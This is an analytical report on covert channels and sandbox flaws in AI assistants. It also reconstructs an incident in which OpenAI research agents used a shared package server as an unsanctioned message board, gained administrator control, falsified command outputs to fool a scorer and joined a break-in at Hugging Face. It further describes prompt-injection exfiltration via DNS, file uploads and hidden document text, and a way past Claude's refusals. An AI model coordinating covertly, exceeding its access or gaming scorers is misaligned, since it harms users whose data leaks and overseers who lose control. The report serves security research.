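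Some headlines fit these conditions poorly. TechRadar's said that the bug "let strangers read Gmail messages". The title of CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) means "Other people's Gmail can be read with ChatGPT", and the article says that ChatGPT mistakenly allowed some Gmail users to read the mail of others. A reader would imagine something like the fault of March 2023, when people saw strangers' chat titles without having tried to obtain them. But according to the CNews article, the only people who could have been affected were those who had pasted a malicious prompt, sent a message in a prepared chat or used a GPT with a hidden instruction. The article also reports that the channel was already closed, so "can" in the title should have been "could". Divya's title, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (2026), is more accurate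 because it mentions attackers and claims only that the theft was possible.

The headlines were more accurate about severity. A stranger without a password could obtain private email from a person whose only mistake was to continue a shared chat. The headlines exaggerated how many people were exposed, and only OpenAI has the records to estimate that number.

### Gmail and everything else

News reports often list Gmail, files, past conversations and other connected services together, although the evidence for each is different.

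| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| One account could read what another had written | Tested with two accounts |
| The channel could carry data too large for one property | Tested by splitting and reassembling the data |
| A victim's session could collect a task, read Gmail and return the result in one turn | Demonstrated |
| The method could also take the current conversation and the files in the sandbox | Inferred, with very little doubt |
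| It could take the user's other conversations | Inferred, and dependent on what the session can see |
| It could take data from Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub | Inferred, and dependent on each connector |
| Someone used it against real users | No reported evidence |

medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) presents conversation history, files and the contents of connected apps as all readable through the channel, and treats Gmail as one test case. Gulf News is more careful and describes everything beyond Gmail as potential.

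The difference hardly matters for the current conversation and the sandbox's files, because the conversation is in the model's context whenever it answers, and the container that writes to the package service also holds the files. Stealing either takes fewer steps than stealing email did. Gulf News includes "previous conversations" among the data at risk, while IlSoftware.it refers only to the history of the conversation under attack. An older chat, however, would be at risk only if ChatGPT made some of it available to the new session, as a memory feature might.

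ChatGPT reaches Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub through connectors, as it does Gmail, so it would be surprising if only the Gmail connector worked. But each connector has its own permissions, and a company's administrator may have restricted some of them. Reading an email also does not show that ChatGPT would have obeyed a task to send one or to change code on GitHub, which would have tested different controls.

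### A second channel, built on login lockouts

Another group has described a channel that needs no writable properties. The programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026), a software security conference, listed its talk, "Never Say Never: Owning ChatGPT's Secure Sandbox", for October 6. According to the abstract, the researchers turned login lockouts on a shared JFrog package manager into a covert channel.

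According to the abstract, the limits on login attempts were "globally visible", which means that a lockout caused from one sandbox could be detected from others. The channel therefore resembles the one in the hypothetical package service with a 30-second lock.

According to AppSec Day Israel's abstract, the channel was half-duplex, meaning it could carry data in both directions but only one at a time. The two parties have to take turns because if both cause lockouts in the same period, neither can tell whose signal it is observing.

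The abstract describes the channel as reliable but gives no speed, error rate or lockout length. The claim is plausible. The main source of noise would be other people's failed logins, which should rarely happen by accident because ChatGPT's sandboxes log in automatically with a password prefilled by OpenAI. Low speed is a greater handicap, because a lockout conveys a few bits at best, while a property can hold a paragraph. Both parties also have to be active at the same time, because a late receiver would find nothing once the lockout had expired.

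Such a channel would also have been easy to notice, because each signal might have stopped other customers from installing libraries, and the abstract lists denial of service among its techniques. An engineer investigating failed installations could have found the lockouts without suspecting a leak. The abstract also describes ways around ChatGPT's checks on code and outgoing web requests. If the outgoing requests worked as described, an attacker would have had a faster way to steal data than lockouts.

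The lockout channel matters mainly because, as in the hypothetical service, it would have survived a switch to a read-only login. The abstract does not identify the server the researchers used. If it was the one in Bukhteyev's study, retiring it closed both channels, although a replacement that locked all users out together would have reopened the slower lockout channel.

The only source for this account is an abstract. The programme names speakers for several other talks but none for this one, and no slides or paper have appeared under its title. The organisers published the programme before the event, so it does not prove that the talk took place. The mechanism is sound in theory, but the claim that it worked between ChatGPT accounts has much weaker support than Bukhteyev's claim. Bukhteyev's two-account test is on record, and the resulting report led OpenAI to confirm that it had retired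 the server.

### How often, how reliably and where else

The demonstration proves that data could pass between ChatGPT accounts, but it provides almost no information about how often anyone exploited the flaw. CNews dates the discovery to June 2026. The channel may have been open for some time by then, because Willison had found ChatGPT's containers using an internal package service earlier in the year. His finding does not establish that the containers could already change properties. Nobody has reported an attack on a real user, but this is only weak reassurance, because a victim would have had little to report beyond an unexpected label. Better evidence would have to come from OpenAI's logs, if the server recorded changes to properties. The idea was not hard to come up with, since OpenAI's own research agents passed messages through an internal Artifactory server in a separate incident.

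The articles about the study add little evidence because they all draw on Check Point Research's account. OpenAI's statement is more useful, but it confirms only that the server was retired, not that email was stolen. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment now that the server is gone.

The attack's reliability is just as uncertain. If the researchers had tried the complete attack only once and it had worked, the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. Even that lower limit would be too high if earlier attempts had failed, and people who develop an attack normally adjust it until it succeeds.

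The package service was probably dependable, since a stored value either comes back or does not. The model was less predictable. It had to follow the planted instruction, carry out the task it found, use the connector and write the result back. As a hypothetical example, if each of these four steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed about 66% of the time. At 70% a step, it would succeed about 24% of the time. But an attacker may get more than one chance. If every message from the victim triggered a fresh attempt at that 24% rate, the chance of at least one success in ten messages would be about 94%. Actual success rates would also change whenever OpenAI updated the model or its safeguards.

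Check Point Research warns that other AI platforms may have the same weakness. Eli Smadja, who manages its security research group, told medianet that companies must expect attackers to try to misuse any authorised function. This is sensible advice for companies deciding what to connect to an assistant, but it is not evidence about any particular product, and Check Point sells security.

For the same attack to work elsewhere, different customers' sandboxes must be able to reach a common service, and one must be able to change something there that another can detect. The assistant must also have access to private data and be open to an attacker's instructions. Most of the leading assistants can reach private data through connectors, and none is immune to prompt injection, so whether the attack would work depends largely on the shared service. Anthropic's containers for developers cannot install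 libraries, which rules out a channel through a package service like OpenAI's, but not through some other system that the containers share. Researchers can establish whether a given platform is vulnerable only by testing it with two accounts, as Bukhteyev did.

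## Other reported sandbox flaws in ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Amazon Bedrock

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported other sandbox flaws in ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock platform. Most crossed a different boundary from the package-service channel. They let data out to the internet, mixed files between one user's sessions, or let code take control of the host machine. Only the Claude flaw sent a user's data to another customer's account at the same provider. A fault in NVIDIA's software caused the worst exposure of other customers, on two platforms that host AI models.

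### How a name lookup carried data out of ChatGPT

Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numeric address for a name such as reports.example.com. The owner of example.com decides what that name refers to, and runs or rents a server that answers queries about it. To find the address, a program queries a resolver, which queries other servers in turn until it reaches the owner's server, then returns the answer.

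The domain owner's server receives the full name in each DNS query, even if no such name exists. A program that looks up smith-diabetes.example.com therefore sends the words "smith" and "diabetes" to the owner of example.com. The resolver forwards the query, so the program never connects to the owner's server. A sandbox that blocks every connection to the internet can still leak data this way if its code can use the resolver. The owner can also send data back into the sandbox, because the owner's server chooses the numbers in its answer and a program can read them as text rather than as an address.

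Check Point Research used ChatGPT's DNS lookups to pass data in both directions. The attack began when the victim pasted a malicious prompt into a chat, after which every new message could leak. Depending on the prompt's wording, the leak could contain the user's own words, text from an uploaded file or a summary by the model. The researchers suggested that an attacker could advertise the prompt as a trick for unlocking paid features, since a victim would then expect it to contain strange blocks of text. Apart from the prompt, the attacker needed only a domain name and a server to answer lookups for it.

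In a second version, the researchers put the instructions into a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A test user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave one, but it also sent the patient's identity and the medical assessment to the researchers' server. The builder of a GPT normally has no access to its users' conversations. The transfer could be short because the model had already reduced the document to its most sensitive conclusion.

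When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. Check Point Research says the model assumed its sandbox could not send data out, and so did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. This is plausible, though the researchers had also written the GPT's instructions, which may have influenced the reply. Either way, the denial is not evidence that the data stayed in the sandbox, because the model receives the text a program returns but no record of the network traffic the program causes.

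The researchers also obtained a remote shell, which let them run commands in the container from their own computer. They needed the model to run the program that opened the shell, but their later commands bypassed the model and its safety checks. The shell could read uploaded files but could not open a connected mailbox, because connectors work through the model.

All of this took place in the victim's own container. The study reports no access to other users' containers and gives no transfer speed or success rate. OpenAI confirmed the problem and said it had already identified it internally.

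### The same gap in Amazon's sandbox

Companies use Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to build and run AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs each session's code in a separate microVM, and the company chooses how much network access the code has. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised one setting, "Sandbox", as complete isolation with no external access. Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust found that code under this setting could still look up public domain names through DNS (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries*, 2026).

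McQuade told the sandbox to connect to a domain name he was monitoring. The connection failed, but the preceding DNS lookup reached his server. AWS wanted a fuller demonstration, so he built a two-way channel. Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded output, just under the 63 that DNS allows between two dots, and each reply carried three characters of an encoded command. This imbalance suits an attacker because stolen files are longer than commands.

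His encoding, base64, turns every three bytes into four characters, so a 60-character lookup holds 45 bytes. A 200-character summary would need five lookups, and a 600,000-character document about 13,300. BeyondTrust doesn't give a speed, but at an assumed ten lookups a second the document would take 22 minutes, so a low rate would protect very little here. The same document would take about nine years through the hypothetical login lockout.

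McQuade got instructions into the sandbox by hiding them in a spreadsheet. An agent that passed the spreadsheet's contents to its model could then produce code that followed the instructions. In his demonstration, the sandbox read invented customer records, access keys and revenue figures from S3, AWS's file-storage service, and sent them out through lookups. He had set up both the storage and the attack, so the test does not show how many companies' chatbots an outsider could have exploited this way. A real attacker would have needed a chatbot that let a user's file influence its code, and a sandbox with permission to read something valuable.

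AWS grants that permission through a role attached to the sandbox, which determines which of the company's stored data the code may use. The default role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore was too broad. It allowed the code to read every S3 storage area in the company's account and gave it full access to the company's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. A company's chatbot may serve thousands of people, and their sessions may all use one such role. Code running for one person could then read files about all the others, despite the separate microVMs, and the chatbot might display them. The lookups added a way to send the data to someone outside.

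Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same gap in a different way. Its researchers noticed that each microVM held a web address for uploading logs to S3, and reasoned that a program could not find S3 without name lookups. They successfully looked up an Amazon name, as expected, but also google.com. They then looked up a name that began with "my-secret" under their own domain, and it appeared in their server's records. Because two teams reproduced the leak separately, there is little doubt about it. AWS confirmed that the setting permitted lookups so that code could use S3. According to BeyondTrust, AWS introduced a fix in November 2025, withdrew it within weeks and then decided to change the documentation instead. AWS closed the gap in April 2026.

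The upload address was another possible channel, because it led to storage that belonged to AWS itself and may have held logs from many customers' sandboxes. However, it accepted uploads to only one fixed location, and Unit 42 reports no way to read anything back. In Kemmerer's table, the stored logs would have an M but no R, so they could not serve as a channel.

Exploiting these flaws did not require escaping a microVM. Stronger isolation between a sandbox and its host does not stop DNS queries that the provider's own resolver forwards to external servers.

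### An allowed address in Claude's network rules

A provider can also let a sandbox reach a short list of internet addresses. Anthropic did this in 2025 for Claude's sandbox, though not for its separate containers for developers, which have no internet access. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but its list of permitted addresses began with api.anthropic.com, which programs use to reach Anthropic's services. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, realised that code in the sandbox could use this address to reach an attacker's account as easily as the user's.

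Programs can store files with Anthropic by sending them with an API key, a long password that identifies a customer, and the files go into that customer's account. Claude's network rules checked the address of a request but not whose key it contained. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a test in which Rehberger hid instructions in a document and included a key to his own account. When a test user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude wrote the user's most recent conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account, where he could open it.

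The stolen conversation came from a different session. Claude had recently become able to search a user's past chats, so an instruction in a new chat could reach old ones. Rehberger carried out this theft on Claude, whereas the equivalent theft of older ChatGPT conversations through the package service was only an inference. An attacker could take data quickly because the interface accepted multiple files of up to 30 MB each.

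Claude's refusals were a greater obstacle. The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, which he did not record, but Claude then refused the instructions for a long time. The visible key was especially likely to trigger a refusal, and encoding it did not reliably help. He eventually got past the refusals by adding harmless code. He gives no success rate, and his experience suggests that the result of one attempt would have been a poor predictor of the next. The attack also required network access, which was on by default under certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

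The route closely resembled the package-service channel. In both, data passed from one account to another through a provider's service that many sandboxes could reach, and the attacker did not need a server. But every ChatGPT sandbox already had a login that could change the shared properties, whereas in Rehberger's attack the malicious document supplied the login. Checking only the permissions that Anthropic had given the sandbox would therefore not have revealed the problem. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on the list would allow similar transfers but did not demonstrate one.

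An attack on Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with folders on a user's computer, used the same address. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and then uploads a file with hidden instructions. Willison's post of the same title (2026) explains that the instructions included the attacker's own key and had the agent upload any files it could see. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, but this did not prevent the upload because the network rules permitted it.

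### Custom GPTs that shared a folder

A container can also leak data without sending it out, if two programs that should not see each other's files share the container. Until May 2024, all of a user's GPTs shared one container. In a test described on Embrace The Red, Rehberger uploaded a file to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened a GPT someone else had built and asked it to list the files in its working folder. The list included his file, and the container's machine name was the same in both conversations.

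An attacker needed to publish a GPT with code execution switched on and wait for a user to open it while the container still held that user's files. ChatGPT eventually discarded idle containers, but users could not tell when, and the command Rehberger had once used to force a reset no longer worked.

Each container ran only one user's sessions, but some of its files might belong to other people. The builder of a GPT can supply reference documents, called knowledge files, which ChatGPT copied into the container as soon as the GPT ran code. Someone who used GPTs from two builders could therefore have unknowingly exposed one builder's documents to the other's GPT. Rehberger warned that knowledge files from private GPTs could leak this way, though the test he describes step by step uses only the user's own file.

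He did not show a GPT sending the files to its builder. The GPT would have needed a way to send data out of the container, such as a request to an outside service, which ChatGPT asks the user to approve. The name lookups that Check Point Research later exploited would have sent data out without that approval, if they already worked at the time. A malicious GPT could have overwritten files without sending anything out, for example by changing the figures in a spreadsheet that the user then analysed in another chat.

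Rehberger saw no sign of the same sharing between chats in Google's Bard, now called Gemini, so a hosted assistant could run code without using one folder for all of a user's sessions.

### From Copilot's sandbox to its host

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, had a better-isolated sandbox. It had no internet connection and, unlike ChatGPT's and Amazon's sandboxes, could not look up domain names. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) also reports that he could not communicate with other Copilot sessions on the same account or on different ones. He eventually escaped the sandbox through the host.

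Copilot's sandboxes run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Lahav, a researcher at Rubrik Zero Labs, found that code in the sandbox could reach an Azure service on the host that required no login. The service helped machines obtain the software for their containers, and Copilot's code did not need access to it. The service mishandled the names that callers gave it. Lahav used this flaw to write files to the host's disk, and later to run his own code there with full control of the host.

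Before Lahav found the way out, he knew only that he could store a name in the service and then check whether it existed, which is all a storage channel needs. He tried to make the service keep data from one session to the next and failed. Two accounts could have used it as a channel only if their sandboxes had reached the same copy of the service, and his session turned out to run on its own machine.

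The host did have an internet connection. Lahav first planned to use it only to copy documents that users gave Copilot to process, which would have yielded little because most of a person's mail and files never enter the sandbox. He later realised that an attacker could also use the connection to send prompts to Copilot. The attacker's question would travel from the host to the sandbox and reach Copilot as a program's output. If earlier instructions had told Copilot to obey that output, it would answer the question using the victim's permissions and send the answer back the same way. Lahav called the attack ChatMate.

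The earlier instructions came from a Word document with text hidden behind a white rectangle. The victim had to upload the document to Copilot, and Copilot had to run the code inside. Notes by an audience member, *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, include an example in which the attacker asks what is on the victim's calendar, learns of a meeting about buying a company and then asks about that company. Bukhteyev's attack on ChatGPT also allowed follow-up questions, but each had to wait for the victim's next message. ChatMate could continue until Copilot reached its turn limit.

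Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Lahav recorded his demonstration, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker. He says the rest of the demonstration was real. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that a container could break out to its host through the unprotected service, and records no known exploitation. The advisory does not cover the part of the attack that controlled Copilot, and the main evidence for that part is Lahav's account.

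Lahav did not reach another customer's data. He looked for other customers' containers from the host and found none. This fits Microsoft's description of the product underneath Copilot, in which a virtual machine separates each session from the rest. The host he took over was itself a virtual machine, and he does not report escaping it.

### When an escape exposes other customers

An escape is much more serious if the host holds the keys to systems that serve all customers. Wiz, a cloud security company, demonstrated this with a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use the host's NVIDIA chips. AI hosting companies rely on the toolkit to run their customers' models on those chips. Wiz found the flaw in 2024 and presented its effects on hosting companies in 2025.

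The toolkit runs with the host's privileges while a container starts. It checked that certain files were inside the container, then mounted them where programs expect them. Wiz explains that a specially prepared container could change the files after the check but before the mount, so that the toolkit mounted the host's entire disk instead. The researchers used this access to gain full control of the host.

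The attacker had to control the container's contents, but customers normally supply their own containers on a platform that runs their models. The attacker therefore needed an account but no prompt injection or mistake by a victim. Every attack on an assistant described above required someone to first paste a prompt, open a GPT or hand over a document.

According to Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Wiz's researchers escaped from their own container on Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and found the password to a central Redis database. The database also held the work queue for other customers' public and private models. Anyone who controlled it could potentially read or interfere with the prompts and the models' answers. At Paperspace, a service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, the host held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines.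 These credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secret keys.

On Azure, the same flaw gave the researchers no access to other customers, according to a conference summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). The summary describes the exposure at Replicate as limited and the takeover at DigitalOcean as complete. All three companies ran the same faulty software, so the outcome depended on what each had made reachable from the host. At Replicate and DigitalOcean, a shared central service again connected the accounts, so it hardly mattered whose containers were on the attacker's machine. The attacker did, however, have to break into the host to reach that service.

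Wiz published a second toolkit flaw in July 2025. Its report, *NVIDIAScape*, shows that a malicious container could take over its host by influencing a helper program that NVIDIA's software ran during start-up. Wiz demonstrated this on a test machine and warned that a malicious customer could steal the data and models of other customers on the same hardware. As a precedent, it cited its researchers' access to customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, but they had gained that access through the first flaw.

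Both toolkit flaws required the attacker to supply the container. ChatGPT and Claude users can have code run in a container but do not supply it, so they could not necessarily have done the same. Wiz found that the first flaw also affected containers under gVisor, the software that Anthropic uses for claude.ai's sandbox. Host files could appear inside the container, though the last step to full control needed changes on some systems. The risk applies only where a gVisor container uses the NVIDIA toolkit, and code that draws a chart from a spreadsheet rarely needs a graphics chip.

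### Which flaws were covert channels

Under NIST's definition, neither party to a covert channel exceeds its access rights. The name-lookup flaws in ChatGPT and AgentCore meet this condition, because the sandboxes allowed lookups and anyone may run a server that answers for a domain. Carrying a medical assessment is also an unintended use of lookups, which exist to find addresses. Check Point Research calls its discovery a side channel, but "covert channel" is the better term because the program in the container deliberately sent the data. Both flaws created storage channels, since the name held the message and the timing of the lookup did not matter.

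Claude's file interface was an open channel built to receive files, but the network rules wrongly let the sandbox use it with someone else's key. The shared GPT folder and the host escapes were isolation failures that let code reach files or machines the provider should have isolated from it. Unlike the package-service channel, none of these flaws was a covert channel between accounts.

| Case | Boundary that failed | Shared component | Where data could go | Type |
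|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, name lookups | Sandbox and internet | Name resolver | Attacker's server | Covert storage channel |
| Amazon AgentCore, name lookups | Sandbox and internet | Name resolver | Attacker's server | Covert storage channel |
| Claude, file uploads | Sandbox and internet, then accounts | Anthropic's file interface | Attacker's Anthropic account | Open channel with inadequate rules |
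| Custom GPTs | Sessions of one user | Container and its working folder | A GPT from another builder | Plain isolation failure |
| Copilot, ChatMate | Sandbox and host | Azure service on the host | Attacker's server (connection simulated) | Plain isolation failure |
| NVIDIA toolkit at Replicate | Sandbox and host, then accounts | Central Redis queue | Another customer | Plain isolation failure |
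| NVIDIA toolkit at DigitalOcean | Sandbox and host, then accounts | Cluster and its credentials | Another customer | Plain isolation failure |

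## An incident reconstructed from logs: OpenAI's agents and the package service

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing used an internal package service to exchange messages. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, issuing one command after another. Each ran in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents isolated from each other. Nobody told them to communicate, and no outside attacker took part.

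On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report based on its logs. It also published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day as the technical report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review of the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

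All the sandboxes belonged to one company, so the boundary that failed was between sessions, not between customers' accounts. As in Check Point Research's study of ChatGPT accounts, the mechanism was a shared Artifactory server.

### From a stray file to a message board

Many of the research sandboxes had no direct internet access and got their software libraries from an Artifactory server that OpenAI ran in its research environment. Many also used the same login.

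OpenAI's table of events begins on April 20, with the first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the server. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the earliest relevant activity to May 8, where the narrative part of OpenAI's report starts. The dates are compatible because the table gives no reason for the April 20 write, and the May 8 write is the first that OpenAI explains. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that day using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server.

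On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its sandbox. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its recorded reasoning shows that it did not expect this to work. The next day, other agents exploring the server began finding such notes and adding their own, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared login let agents write files as well as download libraries, so they could use the board without breaking into anything.

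OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. It trains its models to work together through a special tool, and believes that some of them carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself or to test what the system would accept. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone and began collaborating there. This sometimes helped them finish a task, so training reinforced it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

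These agents had not agreed on a code beforehand, as the sender and receiver in a classic covert channel do. Wijk and colleagues were surprised at how readily agents understood messages that seemed to lack essential context. They suggest that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share much of that context. If so, agents running on the same model in two sandboxes need less preparation to use a channel than programs written by two strangers would.

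On June 17, agents exchanged the first confirmed two-way message on a second Artifactory server. On June 26, according to a transcript that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, an agent discovered that others were using properties as a bulletin board. Bukhteyev used the same feature to pass data between ChatGPT accounts.

### Missed warnings and a partial fix

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected something in the research environment scanning for open network ports. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents in it were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

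The agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the server offline. Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research sandboxes, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It also replaced the server with a rebuilt one, which erased the messages as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders at the company had described it eight days earlier.

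OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The first agents in the outside reviewers' data began work at about 21:00 UTC, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were exchanging messages again. An agent would write its message as the name of a discussion page that did not exist, then request that page from the server. The server stored the name in its cache, where other agents could see it.

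Another agent found that it could create folders in a cache without logging in. OpenAI's table lists the first folder, created at 16:01 UTC on July 8, as the first message on the new board. Wijk and colleagues put the first real message at about 23:00. The earlier folder was probably a test, because they describe an agent that created several test entries and realised about seven hours later that it could use folder names to ask for help. By then it had concluded that its task was impossible. Other agents listed the folders, read the request and replied by creating their own folders.

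### Why the fix left the service open

| Where the message was | What an agent had to do | When agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file | Write a file | From May 12 until the rebuild |
| A property of a stored item | Set the property | June 26, and again after the rebuild |
| The name of a requested page | Request the page | July 8 |
| The name of a folder | Create the folder | From July 8 |

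In Kemmerer's table, each of these would have its own row with both an M and an R, because one sandbox can change it and another can read it. Removing the M from one row leaves the others unchanged. OpenAI removed the login that agents had used to write files, but the new server still let agents create folders without logging in.

The page names are the hardest case for a provider, because an agent that requests a page is using the service as intended, to fetch things from outside and keep copies. The hypothetical package service had the same weakness. A provider can forbid writing files and setting properties without inconveniencing anyone who wants to install a library, but it cannot forbid fetching. It would instead have to stop one sandbox from seeing traces of what another has fetched.

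Artifactory did not isolate users from each other, and Wijk and colleagues understand that its makers did not design it to. They also found that posting folder names required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Before the new message board existed, agents could see in the cache which packages others had downloaded. This was a side channel, because the agents downloading packages were not trying to communicate. It led to the covert channel by revealing that other agents were there.

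In July, OpenAI was closing a route to administrator control, not the message board. Engineers who had set out to stop the messages might have found the folder feature too, but they would then have had to find every other feature that could hold a message, and Lampson doubted that anyone could make that kind of complete list. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that JFrog has fixed the flaws through which agents reached the internet, but the original message board did not depend on a flaw, so software updates would not have stopped the messages either. On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes' environment.

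### The scale of the traffic

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. The messages and files averaged about one every six seconds. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority took part.

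The count excludes the earlier message board of May and June, for which OpenAI gives no total. It also counts each file once, although folder names are short and agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of them. The files posted between July 7 and 13 took up about 973,000 entries. Two published examples each hold around 180 characters of encoded data. If they are typical, the agents moved roughly 130 megabytes through folder names, at an average of about 2,400 bits per second, well above the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" rate. The estimate is rough and combines many senders, but it shows that agents can move a lot of data through a feature that wasn't meant to carry it.

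Since the board had no logins, any agent could post under any name. On July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys for checking the signatures. An attacker using a shared service to control a victim's session could also use signatures to stop third parties from issuing commands.

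About 700 of the agents later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. They used the message board to share what they found and divide up tasks.

### What the logs add to a demonstration

Bukhteyev's test proves that a channel between ChatGPT accounts could work, but not that anyone would come across it without looking for it. OpenAI's agents found several such channels in one product within three months while looking for missing files and test answers.

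The test conditions made discovery more likely, however. The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of these tasks, and some are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to join in. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI notes that the agents that revived the message board on July 8 came from a model that had trained while the first board was running. The rebuild had erased the old messages but not what the model had learned, so the second discovery was not fully independent of the first.

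The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, such as filters for dangerous cybersecurity work and a second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That figure does not measure how often a ChatGPT session would leave a note on a shared server, which is a much milder act. The reduction was also in the model's behaviour, and the server would still have stored a note from any program that sent one.

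According to the logs, the channel outlasted the sandboxes that used it. Deleting a sandbox at the end of a session does not help if its data has already been copied elsewhere. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent posted its notes as an encoded file, and the new agent took over the research and was soon assigning work to hundreds of others. On July 19, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache.

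No demonstration could have tested how OpenAI's staff would react. The messages were easy to recognise, since most consisted of readable English words and nearly all began with "zz", a prefix that put them at the top of the listing agents used. Yet the new message board ran for 11 days before it was discovered through a July 19 alert about unusual use of the server's credentials, not about the messages. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim comes from a retrospective test, and OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitor. Such monitoring would also be less useful against a person who writes the commands and encrypts the data.

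### What outsiders could check

Almost all the evidence about the message board comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the company's premises and worked with data its staff had selected. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but the reviewers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the stray file in April, the first request in May and the missed warnings. Its admission that it missed warnings is more credible because it had an incentive to play them down, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it missed others.

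OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside review. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details about how the main model was trained and used. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they wanted companies to remain willing to invite investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions it gave the agents and the real messages its staff had shown at a conference. The outside review partly makes up for this by quoting many messages and summarising the instructions.

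The data for July is fairly complete, but parts of many transcripts are missing. The reviewers tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose recorded form or output an agent had falsified, apparently as small trials of a way to fool the scorer. Agents also had administrator control of the server before OpenAI copied the messages on July 20. The reviewers found no sign that agents had successfully altered or deleted messages, but could not rule it out.

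The text was far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They sometimes took a while to notice its errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. These problems matter more for their account of the agents' motives than for their count of the messages, which came from searching for fixed patterns.

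Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs for July 9 to 13, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These records support the account of the break-in but cannot confirm what agents wrote to each other inside OpenAI.

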